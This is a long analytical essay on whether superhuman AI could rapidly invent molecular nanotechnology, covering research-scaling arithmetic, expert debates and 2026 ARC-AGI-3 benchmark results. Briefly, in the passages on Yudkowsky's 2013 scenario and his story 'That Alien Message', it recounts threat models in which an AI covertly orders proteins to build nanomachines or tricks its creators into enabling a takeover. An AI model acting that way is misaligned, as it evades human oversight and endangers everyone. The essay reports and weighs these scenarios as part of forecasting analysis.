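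Human science may have a limit that nobody has reached, but nothing in the history of mechanosynthesis so far looks like one. The imaging problem ended the diamond experiments, but another team avoided it by using a different surface and a different microscope.

### Ten thousand people and a billion years

In a 2023 comment on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed a thought experiment that pushes human-level thinking almost as far as it could go. The review, by the pseudonymous physicist titotal, put molecular nanotechnology at least 60 years away. Another commenter, Max H, had argued that if humans can develop such a technology at all, then human-level AIs can too, by definition. Greenblatt's version limits the resources those AIs would have.

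Greenblatt guessed that 10,000 of the smartest engineers and scientists would have about a 40 per cent chance of inventing nanotechnology if they were immortal, had perfect memories, and could think about the problem for a billion years. They would have 10^30 arithmetic operations for simulations over the whole period. They could run only the experiments that an AI in a hurry would get to run, which means almost no interesting ones.

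The team would put in 10^13 researcher-years. A million copies of a human-level researcher, each running ten thousand times faster than a brain, would need a thousand calendar years to match that. Shared equally, the team's computing comes to about three billion operations per second for each person, less than an ordinary laptop can do. With nearly unlimited thought, fixed computing and almost no experiments, the thought experiment isolates how much people could get out of existing knowledge by thinking about it for long enough.

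If 40 per cent is about right, no better mind could show a qualitative shift on this budget, because the definition requires human-level minds to have almost no chance. A figure close to zero would be harder to interpret. The team might fail because nobody in it could think of the answer, or because the answer depended on facts missing from the existing evidence. A better mind would help with the first problem but perhaps not the second.

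Greenblatt was arguing with someone who ran a company in the field and thought the team would certainly fail. In a comment since deleted, this critic compared the team to people who have a billion years to guess how many fingers somebody is holding up behind their back. That comparison is too harsh, because physicists already know the equations that govern how atoms bond. But nobody can solve those equations exactly for more than a few particles, as titotal stresses, and approximations can be wrong. If a processor in 2006 did a few billion operations per second, the simulation that placed carbon on diamond took around 10^18 operations. The immortal team could run about a trillion simulations of that size. However, that simulation and an earlier one disagreed about a single chemical step, and running either of them a trillion times would not show which was right. The team would need better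 approximations and some way to check them against existing published measurements.

Greenblatt offered the figure as an intuition, based on two others. One is that anything physically possible has perhaps an even chance of being achievable with enough intelligence. The other is that a similar team, given the books of 1900 and plenty of video of the world at that time, could probably have invented aeroplanes, rockets and almost everything else since, and made them work the first time. But we know those inventions are possible because somebody made them. Nanotechnology may not be possible, so the comparison makes the task look easier than it is.

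The team is also better than human in some respects. Vinge expected a human-like mind running a million times faster than ours to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. That mind would experience those weeks as tens of thousands of years, far less than the team's billion years. An AI might avoid burnout by starting fresh copies that read their predecessors' notes, although the reading would take up more and more of each copy's time.

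### More minds instead of faster ones

A million years of thought could come from one very fast mind or from a million ordinary ones, but the two would not achieve the same things. A group needs work that it can divide, loses time to communication, and doesn't finish any single piece of the work sooner than one ordinary mind would. For these reasons, *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a fast mind could do at least as well as a comparable group at almost anything. Work that benefits from a variety of knowledge and approaches may be an exception, though a fast mind could also try different approaches one after another.

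Economists describe the diminishing returns with a formula. If *S* people work on a problem at the same time, the pace of research is proportional to *S*^λ, where λ is usually less than one because people duplicate each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse use λ = 0.75, so a hundred times as many researchers would make progress about 32 times as fast (100^0.75). Suppose a hundred people would take 60 years to develop molecular nanotechnology. Ten thousand people would take a little under two years by this rule, while a hundred people who each thought a hundred times faster would take about seven months. Both figures leave out the time spent waiting for experiments.

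The value of λ is uncertain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites some evidence that it is above 0.5. It also cites a 2024 paper by Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that about half of the apparent duplication is really a fall in researchers' average ability as a field grows, because the ablest people tend to become researchers first. Copies of an AI would not get worse in this way, so their λ might be closer to one. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that in some fields exceptional researchers are hundreds of times more productive than their colleagues. An AI project could run a million copies of such a researcher, which no human institution has been able to do.

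The formula may be wrong for very large groups. If researchers divide up the easy-to-divide work first, then as more of them join, more of the remaining work has to be done in order, and extra people become almost useless. The paper credits the economist Phil Trammell with a version of this idea, in which the pace grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers. If adding a few people today has the same effect as under the 0.75 rule, then *k* times as many researchers work 1 + 0.75 ln *k* times as fast. The table compares the rules, ignoring for now that the problems may get harder.

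| Rule | Speedup from 100 times as many researchers | Speedup from 10 million times as many |
|---|---|---|
| No duplication (λ = 1) | 100 | 10 million |
| λ = 0.75 | 32 | 178,000 |
| λ = 0.5 | 10 | 3,200 |
| Logarithmic | 4.5 | 13 |

The 0.75 rule and the logarithmic rule give almost the same result for a small increase, but they differ by a factor of more than ten thousand for the increases that AI might bring. No field has grown ten million times larger within a few years, so there is no direct evidence about which rule is more accurate.

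### What larger groups have achieved

A 1999 chess game came fairly close to an experiment on group size. Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest player, played against "the World", a team of tens of thousands of people who analysed moves suggested by four world-class players and voted on which to play. Kasparov won. This was a single game, and voting is a poor way to organise expertise, so a better-run team might have beaten him. Chess is also hard to divide among people, because each move depends on the ones before it. Still, the result suggests that numbers alone are a poor substitute for ability in work that is hard to divide.

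Much larger groups have worked on technology, and the results look discouraging. According to Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, whose figures MacAskill and Moorhouse use, the effective number of researchers in the world rose about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020, while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2022) gives examples from particular industries. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Chip makers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but they had to increase research spending so much that the productivity of that research fell eighteenfold.

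These records do not separate the effect of adding researchers from the effect of problems getting harder. Thorstad, a philosopher, thinks harder problems are mainly responsible for the declining returns, because researchers make the easy discoveries first and the remaining ones are harder for anyone to make. An AI would have one advantage, since part of the difficulty for people is how much they have to learn before they can contribute. But Thorstad expects AI researchers to face the same declining returns eventually.

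A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 5* blamed the way science is organised instead. The participant counted significant advances in four published lists and found that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. The number of scientists had probably risen by about as much, so the total number of advances had hardly changed. The participant concluded that adding scientists now accomplishes almost nothing, because the scientific community cannot absorb what they produce.

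Others in the discussion disagreed. A physicist who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, described how quickly that field had become harder. The first experiment, which won a Nobel Prize, involved making a sheet, attaching a few wires and measuring it at low temperature. A few years later, a publishable experiment might involve stacking perfect sheets of different materials, attaching many wires in exact positions, and then destroying the surface underneath without leaving a wrinkle. The physicist also asked whether anyone believed that science would advance just as fast if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. This is a good objection, because lists of famous discoveries have room for about the same number of entries in any era, and each modern entry depends on many smaller results that nobody lists.

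Over a much longer period, larger populations and faster progress have gone together. *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), attributes the acceleration of economic growth over the past 10,000 years to a cycle in which more people produced more ideas, better technology produced more food and goods, and these supported more people. The cycle ended in the late nineteenth century, when people in richer countries stopped having more children as they grew wealthier. Since then, a growing number of researchers has roughly offset the falling returns to research. AI could restore the cycle, because extra wealth would again produce more minds. The history fits this account, but population, wealth and knowledge all grew together, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from larger populations.

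Very few people have worked on molecular nanotechnology, unlike drugs and chips, so some of its easiest discoveries may remain. Thorstad allows that declining returns may not severely hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. The next stage or two of nanotechnology might be that close, but a working factory is much further away.

### A century of progress in a decade

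MacAskill and Moorhouse combine the two kinds of diminishing returns in a single equation for technology as a whole:

growth rate of technology = α × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *S* is again the number of researchers, *A* is the level of technology, and α is a constant. The last term represents ideas becoming harder to find. With the paper's value of β = 2.4, each time technology doubles, the growth rate falls to about a fifth of what it was if the number of researchers stays the same. Keeping growth steady takes about nine times as many researchers.

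The number of researchers now grows by about 4 per cent a year, which according to the equation makes technology advance by 1.25 per cent a year. A "century of progress" is a hundred years of advance at this rate, which would multiply what the economy can make from the same labour and equipment by about three and a half. Fitting it into a decade requires technology to advance ten times faster. The number of researchers must immediately rise about 21.5-fold, since 21.5^0.75 = 10, and then grow by 40 per cent a year to keep up as the problems get harder. After ten years it will have grown by a factor of 21.5 × 1.4^10, or about 620. Forethought rounds this up, and estimates that roughly 1,000 times more research effort would bring more than a century of progress in a decade.

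The estimate assumes that an AI's thinking can replace a human researcher's, and that experiments and equipment keep pace. To allow for the likelihood that these assumptions fail, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement tenfold, to 10,000, though the factor of ten is a guess. In their conservative scenario, once AI can do as much research as all human scientists together, AI research effort grows fivefold each year. After a decade it reaches ten million times its starting level, enough for more than 300 years of progress by the equation. Their closing comparison puts the lower end at ten billion times, which does not match that scenario, but even ten million is far more than 10,000.

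The larger doubt is about the equation. Under the logarithmic rule, a thousandfold increase in researchers makes research only about six times faster, even before ideas become harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse applied this rule to their ten-million-fold increase and got a little over ten times the present rate of progress. They admit that on these assumptions "the case no longer seems clear".

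They also defend their conclusion by pointing out that progress is an average. A decade could contain a century's worth of progress even if medicine and particle physics did not advance at all, provided that mathematics, computer science and other fields that need few experiments advanced enough. This is a fair defence of a claim about technology in general, but it gives much less support to a claim about one particular technology, especially one that depends on slow work in a vacuum chamber. If molecular nanotechnology advanced at the average rate, 60 years of work would take six.

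### A billion experts

An average over all technology is a poor guide for predictions about nanotechnology. Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho make this point in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). They quote the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a vast population of superhuman AIs to develop technologies like molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. They argue that such predictions depend on both how good the AIs will be and how hard the technology is, and that almost everyone has studied only the first.

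The proposal has three steps. Someone first picks a technology and defines it concretely. They then state their assumptions about the AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast each one thinks, and what equipment they can control. Finally, they estimate how long these workers would take or what resources they would need. Changing the assumptions shows which ones matter. For example, one could estimate how much sooner nanotechnology would arrive with many AIs working at human speed, and then with AIs working a hundred times faster.

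The proposal is exploratory engineering with explicit assumptions about AI, and Denain and Ho know that exploratory engineering has a mixed reputation. They defend it by citing Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before any rocket reached space. They admit that they picked successful examples and that the method's record might look much worse if all its failures were included. A rocket's speed also follows from one short equation, whereas a nanofactory would need thousands of parts to work together.

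A more basic objection is that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do, just as a beginner at chess cannot predict a grandmaster's moves. Denain and Ho answer by starting with an easier case, a billion AIs that are each at least as good as the top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. If these could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion much smarter AIs surely could too, however they thought. This reasoning is sound as long as the smarter AIs have the same equipment. If the billion experts failed, that would not prove that smarter AIs would fail too, but it would show which further abilities they would need.

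We can't tell from the existing formulas whether the billion experts would succeed. If a hundred people were working on the problem now, a billion would be ten million times as many. They would do sixty years of work in about three hours under the 0.75 rule, and in between four and five years under the logarithmic one. Three hours is absurd for anything that people have to build and test. Four to five years sounds reasonable, but the logarithmic rule was fitted to the whole economy, not to work with vacuum chambers and single molecules. To get a better answer, somebody would have to go through the stages from guided reaction to factory and estimate how much of each one a billion experts could do at the same time. Denain and Ho could think of only one public study of this kind for any technology. In that study, Damon Binder found that an economy with plenty of robot labour could double its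 solar power supply in a matter of weeks.

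## What would a change in kind consist of, and could gradual gains produce it?

If a billion human-level experts could not build molecular nanotechnology, a mind that succeeded would need some ability they lack. People who think such an ability is probably needed have mostly pointed to one of four: learning from far fewer examples, searching better for plans, inventing new concepts, and keeping more of a problem in mind at once. Each would help with a real difficulty, but nobody has shown that the work requires more of any of these abilities than people already have.

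### Learning from fewer examples

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI series of reasoning tests, measures intelligence by how efficiently a system picks up new skills, not by how many it already has. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, argues in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that AI reasoning works well only in fields where the underlying model already has plenty of knowledge and its answers can be checked exactly. Programming meets both conditions because there is a vast amount of code to learn from and a program either passes or fails its tests.

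Molecular nanotechnology meets neither condition. AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 measured protein structures, whereas the published record of building with carbon by mechanosynthesis is a few hundred attempts, all by one company, and no working assemblers exist to learn from. A mind that generalised better might see what the failures on bare silicon have in common and predict which tools would fail on diamond. Human experts try to do this too, so the claim that a new kind of intelligence is needed has to be that they do it too poorly to invent nanotechnology.

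### Searching for a plan

Yudkowsky thinks of intelligence mainly as the power to bring about outcomes that would otherwise be extremely unlikely. If you shuffle the parts of a car at random, you will almost never get something that drives. An engineer finds one of the rare working arrangements without trying all the others.

Nanotechnology would require two such searches, one for a working machine and one for a series of steps from present tools to that machine. A better planner might have foreseen the imaging problem that stopped Moriarty's diamond experiments, and started with silicon instead.

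Yudkowsky also thinks that this ability is much the same in every field. People prove theorems with brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and dealing with other people, which suggests that a mind able to do one kind of difficult planning can do most kinds. This inference is weaker for an AI, because people have to prove theorems with abilities that evolved for something else, while an AI can train on theorems directly and may get good at them without the general ability.

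### Inventing concepts

Several sceptics think present AI cannot come up with new ideas. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) describes AI's discoveries up to then as essentially computational, and says a new conceptual idea would be a much more conclusive sign of understanding. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, accepts that a language model could prove theorems from established premises, but calls it "structurally incapable" of the jump to new premises. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* calls for AI that helps scientists devise new conceptual vocabularies. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, has pointed out that people built language, science and a world economy from nothing, without anyone supplying the ideas as training data.

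New concepts are easy to generate. A program could take a long list of mathematical properties and define, for every pair of them, the class of spaces in which anything with the first property also has the second. Mathematicians would ignore nearly all of the thousands of concepts it produced. The researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* that AI with human-level generality is not extremely likely to arrive within ten years. In the surrounding debate, an AI's achievement would count as surprising if mathematicians started taking concepts from its reasoning and building further theory on them.

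It is less clear that nanotechnology needs new concepts than that it needs better plans. Physicists already know the relevant laws, but nobody can design a factory of 10^15 devices by thinking about each atom. Chip designers solved a similar problem by thinking in terms of logic gates instead of electrons, and designers of molecular factories may need an equivalent concept. Zahavy's proposed remedy is to give AI a physically consistent model of the world. That is an engineering project, so the argument does not imply that only a mysterious leap would supply new concepts.

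### Keeping a whole problem in mind

Yudkowsky has noted that brains do not "scale and mesh". A research group can add people but cannot join their brains, so its members have to share what they know through speech and writing. An AI might run as one larger mind, with all its parts in contact.

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) gives some evidence that this would help. The paper describes how experts imagine a course of events step by step to see where it would lead. In a large forecasting contest, the best amateurs predicted political events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants predicted them 100 days ahead. Most had no special knowledge of the subjects, and weighing many separate factors that could make a prediction come true or fail was central to their method. An AI could weigh far more factors. But the paper also notes that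 errors build up in any simulation, so looking further ahead can require exponentially more measurements.

Groups of people already design machines that are too complicated for any one person to keep in mind. Each of the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, for example, has over 100,000 parts. A molecular factory would seem to suit a mind that could hold the whole problem at once, because the factory's power supply, waste heat, raw materials and repairs all affect one another. Such a mind would avoid a lot of meetings and misunderstandings, but that may be an advantage in speed more than in kind.

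### Ngo and Yudkowsky on GPT-3

In 2021 Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, debated whether AI would acquire such abilities gradually. Ngo pointed out that people had expected chess, Go and protein folding to require something close to general intelligence, but systems that could do little else had succeeded at each. He expected the same to happen with theorem proving, programming and many kinds of science. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He could accept an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before any catastrophe, but he considered designing nanomachinery a different class of problem.

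One of Yudkowsky's earlier scenarios supports Ngo here. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) imagined an AI that improved itself until it was clever enough to predict protein structures, then ordered custom proteins from laboratories by e-mail and used them to build nanotechnology. AlphaFold later predicted protein structures without general intelligence, so at least the first step needed much less than Yudkowsky had supposed.

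Much of the debate concerned GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before. Yudkowsky saw its thinking as a shallow rearrangement of patterns from its training text. Ngo replied that there is a continuum from memorising patterns to general intelligence. For example, a system that has to reproduce millions of different sums does better to learn addition than to store every answer. He argued that a model that has to predict more and more text must likewise represent it more abstractly and use some parts to infer others. Since the text describes the real world, the model gradually comes to represent the world too. Ngo admitted that he had adopted this view only after seeing what the GPT models could do.

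Yudkowsky accepted that such a continuum might exist, but doubted that GPT-like systems could keep moving along it. Earlier designs had got stuck, and this one might too, before it learned the vast number of overlapping patterns it would need to match the depth that people achieve with far fewer. GPT-3 could discuss more subjects than almost anyone, but he did not think it could have invented the handaxe if nobody had ever seen one.

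Ngo then asked about a person at the tenth percentile of intelligence, who already has whatever general machinery chimpanzees lack. He expected AI to become better at science than this person before it became fully general. He argued that it would be odd for AI without general intelligence to surpass this person but stall just short of Einstein, since the two human minds are so alike. Yudkowsky answered that such AI would probably stall below even this person, which Ngo called a strong prediction.

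Five years later, Yudkowsky and Ngo can each point to some evidence. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that models trained only to predict text still did poorly on the first ARC-AGI test in March 2026, more than six years after its release. Scores rose when OpenAI and others trained models to reason at length before answering, beginning with o1 and o3 in 2024. This supports Yudkowsky's doubt about simply making GPT larger. However, the reasoning models are still GPT-like networks with extra training, and they now do mathematics far beyond the ability of the person in Ngo's example. Yudkowsky could say that they have therefore acquired general intelligence, but it would then have come from adding a training method to an existing design, which is much closer to what Ngo expected.

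### What chimpanzees lack

This debate rests on a disagreement about why humans do science and chimpanzees, whose brains are much like ours, do not. If the reason is that humans have some new cognitive machinery, a better mind might have further machinery that humans lack.

Ngo doubts there was any such machinery, because the two species separated too recently for much of it to evolve. In Ngo's account, people have larger brains, a range of small adaptations that make them better at learning from others, and a culture that accumulates knowledge. When one chimpanzee discovers a trick, the others copy it badly and it tends to die out. Once our ancestors could copy and teach accurately enough, discoveries began to accumulate, and evolution favoured brains that could use them. So chimpanzees may have a fair amount of general intelligence that evolution never directed towards technology.

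Yudkowsky disagreed but would not describe the missing machinery, saying that a correct description could help someone build dangerous AI. This makes his side very hard to assess. Jaan Tallinn, an investor who funds AI safety research, raised a better objection to Ngo's account. General reasoning and cumulative culture seem to have appeared in our species at about the same time, which would be a strange coincidence if they were separate. Individual scientists have also contributed a great deal, which suggests that reasoning matters more than culture.

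In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch explains the coincidence by treating the two as basically the same ability, because someone who copies a craft has to work out what the craftsman is trying to do. Each may also have made the other more useful. Good reasoners gain more from what others tell them, and people who can talk give each other more to reason about.

Ngo's account fits the short time available better. It also implies that language models, which train on human culture from the start, have already had the benefit that separated us from chimpanzees and cannot gain it again. The researcher Carl Shulman replied that AI might develop kinds of culture that do not work for people. For instance, one copy could pass a skill to a million others without teaching it.

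Both accounts allow gradual change to produce a difference in kind. Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take evolution ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He called the comparison "incredibly oversimplified", but if it is roughly right, selection kept producing large improvements without slowing down much. No generation of our ancestors differed greatly from its parents, yet the difference between chimpanzees and us is qualitative, because no practical number of chimpanzees could do our science.

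Ngo argued that AI might not repeat such a sharp change because people can do the tasks it cannot yet manage. A model that designs good molecular tools but cannot run a microscope is already useful. Our ancestors had no other species to fill such gaps, and on this account that is why culture transformed them abruptly. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He expected early AI to produce new things that depend on doing one task better than people, but not "whole new things" that depend on doing many, as a molecular factory would.

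### A thousand steps without a mistake

Shulman also suggested how small improvements could have large effects. If minds made fewer errors at each step of a long chain of reasoning, the benefit in fields like engineering could be "very superlinear", meaning it would grow much faster than the improvement.

Suppose a design takes 1,000 steps, any mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent and never repaired. A mind that gets each step right with probability *r* will then finish correctly with probability *r*^1000.

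| Reliability per step | Chance of 1,000 correct steps | Length of task with an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

Suppose a task has 1,000 steps and every one must succeed. Raising the reliability of each step from 99 to 99.9 per cent is hard to notice in a single step, but it makes success at the whole task about 8,500 times more likely. The next tenfold reduction in errors makes success only about two and a half times more likely, because the chance was already about 37 per cent. Neither improvement is sudden when measured by the length of task the mind can handle, since each tenfold reduction in errors allows a task about ten times as long.

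A general speedup could make up for some unreliability. If a million copies of the 99 per cent mind attempted the 1,000 steps, about 43 would succeed, which would be enough as long as somebody could tell which ones they were. On a task of 5,000 steps, the chance for each copy falls to about one in 7 × 10^21, too low for any practical number of copies to overcome, while a mind with 99.9 per cent reliability would succeed about once in 150 attempts. The improvement counts as a qualitative shift for this task, even though the better mind differs only in making a tenth as many mistakes.

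This result depends heavily on the assumption that nobody corrects errors. If the weaker mind checked each step and corrected nine mistakes in ten, its reliability would rise from 99 to 99.9 per cent. It would then match the better mind by spending extra time, which a speedup provides. Human scientists and engineers get much of their reliability by checking their work.

Copies of an AI are also likely to share errors, which counts against relying on large numbers of them. If a million copies hold the same false belief about how germanium bonds to carbon, they will all fail at the same step, and checking each other's work will not reveal the mistake. When only an experiment can reveal mistakes, a mind that makes fewer of them has an advantage that extra copies cannot easily match.

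### Do abilities arrive in jumps?

Similar arithmetic was central to a dispute about language models. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, described "emergent abilities", which small models lacked and larger ones had. On tasks such as adding three-digit numbers, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size, and then improved quickly. Nobody could have predicted the improvement by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. If AI progressed this way, a decisive ability might appear with very little warning.

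In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford University argued that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the models. If a ten-digit answer counts only when every digit is correct, a model that gets each digit right half the time will score about 0.1 per cent. At 80 per cent per digit it will score 11 per cent, and at 95 per cent it will score 60 per cent. Steady improvement on each digit therefore looks like a sudden jump in the score. When Schaeffer's group gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the sudden improvements they examined became smooth and predictable.

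They were largely right about the measurements, but an all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters for an invention. A molecular factory with nine-tenths of its parts working might produce nothing, so its first product would surprise anyone who hadn't measured the parts separately.

New methods can also cause jumps in performance that have little to do with scoring. Scores on the first ARC-AGI test stayed low for years while models got larger, then rose when models began to reason before answering.

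### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

ARC-AGI-3, the newest test in the series, shows how hard it is to tell a jump from an accumulation of smaller gains. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026. It consists of simple games on a coloured grid with no instructions, so players have to discover what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many levels they complete and how many actions they take, compared with first-time human players. People can solve all the games, whereas the best AI models scored under 1 per cent at launch.

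*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) gives the official best scores for March and July. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize) gives the September results, and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the November results.

| Month in 2026 | Best model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
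| March | Best at launch | 0.51% | No result |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | No result |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

On the standard setup, the best score rose eightfold between July and September, which looks like a jump. But the difference between the last two columns comes from memory, not from a better model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard software threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of its moves and some short notes. In long games, it also lost the early moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compressed old material instead of deleting it, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

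*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains, again without changing any model. The team's software lets a model write the rules of a game as a computer program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to search for a good plan. If a move does not turn out as the program predicted, the software cancels the rest of the plan and the model can revise its rules. On the public games, three existing models, one of them tested at two levels of effort, scored between 1.2 and 20.2 per cent with the standard setup and between 86.1 and 99.2 per cent with the new software. The team concluded that the models could already understand unfamiliar environments.

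To find out which parts of the software mattered, the team removed them one at a time and had a single model play the ten hardest games. Its score fell from 72.9 per cent to between 52.4 and 62.3 per cent, depending on the part removed. In one level, the model's program had correctly predicted all 252 moves so far, but the model still needed 233 actions to finish when it planned by itself, compared with 65 when it could use the search tools. So learning the rules and planning with them were separate abilities, and ordinary search software could supply much of the planning. Removing the check on each move hurt performance most. Without it, the model carried on with plans that had already gone wrong, and 58 per cent of its actions came after a failed prediction. The thousand-step calculation leaves out this kind of error correction.

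Even concept-building has shown some progress. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of more than 66 approaches to the ARC tests, found that none discovered abstractions spontaneously as people do. By September, according to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra was inventing its own shorthand for the rules and objects of each game and using it to plan. These concepts were small and far from anything that would reorganise a science.

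Part of the rise may come from practice on similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation thinks this happened with its earlier tests, because Google's Gemini 3 used the correct ARC colour code in its reasoning although the instructions had not mentioned it. The official ARC-AGI-3 scores come from games outside the public set, which should limit the problem but does not rule it out. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive but said the key question was how robust the ability is, and expected plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. Inventing nanotechnology would be such a task, whereas an ARC game has fixed rules, responds at once and takes most people a few minutes. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. This is a real advantage in efficiency, but on games that people can already solve.

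The year's progress did not depend on a single breakthrough. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an open-source system that scored 75.56 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard in nine hours, on one graphics card and without internet access. The system keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses for each game, compresses its language model to fit the hardware, and is trained further on records of earlier play. Frieder attributes the score to many such choices working together. Nine months earlier, the best models had scored under 1 per cent on games of the same kind.

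## How many experiments could better thinking save?

A game in ARC-AGI-3 responds to every move immediately, but an experimenter may wait days for a result. If waiting for experiments takes up a fraction *f* of a project's duration, faster thinking alone cannot speed the project up by more than a factor of 1/*f*. Suppose, for illustration, that people would need 40 years to develop molecular nanotechnology, 28 of them for thinking and 12 for waiting. Minds that think 10,000 times faster would finish the thinking in about a day, but the project would still take 12 years, which is only 3.3 times faster.

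If those minds also thought better, and could do without nine experiments in ten, the waiting would fall to 1.2 years and the whole project would be 33 times faster. In general, if thinking runs *s* times faster and the waiting shrinks by a factor of *k*, the new duration as a share of the old one is

(1 − *f*)/*s* + *f*/*k*

| Experiments still needed | Thinking at human speed | Thinking 10,000 times faster |
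|---|---|---|
| All | 40 years | 12 years |
| One in ten | 29 years | 1.2 years |
| One in 1,000 | 28 years | 5 days |

Skipping nine in ten experiments shortens this project by only about a quarter for people, but cuts it to a tenth of its length for the fast minds. A fast AI would therefore have a much stronger reason to save experiments than human scientists have ever had. The number it saves could also measure how well it thinks, as opposed to how fast.

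Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the same arithmetic in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their example, a faster vehicle shortens the journey to a shop but not the time spent shopping. They think research is less constrained than shopping, because a researcher can often replace a test with more thought.

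### Which savings come from better thinking?

A mind that thought 10,000 times faster would need fewer experiments even if it thought no better than we do, because it would have years to study each result before the next one arrived. People already think more and test less when experiments are expensive. Yudkowsky and Soares compare software engineers, who can easily test a program and so run it constantly and fix whatever breaks, with the designers of space probes, who work hard to get everything right before launch. The probe designers run far fewer tests with the same kind of mind.

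We should therefore compare better minds with human-level minds that have had just as long to think. Suppose that a project would take us 1,000 experiments, that human-level minds with 10,000 times as long to think would need 200, and that better minds with the same time would need 100. The better minds need a tenth as many experiments as we do, but the extra time accounts for a factor of five and better thinking for only a factor of two.

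Running fewer experiments does not always save time. Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 experiments in ten monthly rounds of 100, and uses the results of each round to plan the next. A mind that dropped 90 useless experiments from every round would save a lot of material, but the work would still take ten months unless it could also be done in fewer rounds.

A large laboratory can also save time by running experiments before it knows whether it will need them, so more equipment can partly replace better thinking. If every result is a yes or a no and determines the next experiment, a chain of ten could include any of 1,023 different experiments. A laboratory that ran them all at once would have its answer after one round. A chain of 30 could include any of about a billion, which is too many to run at once, but the laboratory could finish it in three rounds of 1,023.

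### The falling apple

Yudkowsky made the strongest claim about doing without experiments in *That Alien Message*, a short story from 2008. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars start to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second. After seven weeks the bits add up to a picture. A second picture arrives ten years later, and a third ten years after that. From these pictures, physicists work out much of the physics of a different universe, whose inhabitants sent the message and are running our universe as a simulation. The aliens think far more slowly than the people in the simulation, who eventually trick them into mixing mail-order proteins that assemble into nanomachines. The takeover lasts three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the people.

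Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of the available evidence. He claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame. It would be seriously considering the theory, he said, though perhaps not as its favourite.

Yudkowsky accepts that such feats have a theoretical limit. One bit of data cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But this limit still allows a lot to be learned from little data. Twenty bits could be enough to identify one possibility among a million. A single photograph contains millions of bits, and a few thousand might be enough to write down the basic laws of physics.

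The computational physicist titotal replied in 2023 that the number of bits matters much less than what they are about. Two apples that each weigh 0.1 kilograms and hang half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about three trillionths of a newton, which is billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze on an apple. In ten seconds, this attraction would move each apple a little over a nanometre. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error.) If the webcam's picture is a metre across and a thousand pixels wide, each apple would move about a millionth of a pixel.

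The webcam would show two apples falling side by side without getting closer together, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract each other. To keep that idea, the AI would have to assume that something about 10^25 times heavier than an apple is hidden below the picture. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on things, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed very heavy lead balls, a delicate balance and protection from draughts. titotal says nobody could do that experiment by accident. titotal's essay also includes pictures of an apple and some grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics made without any law of gravity.

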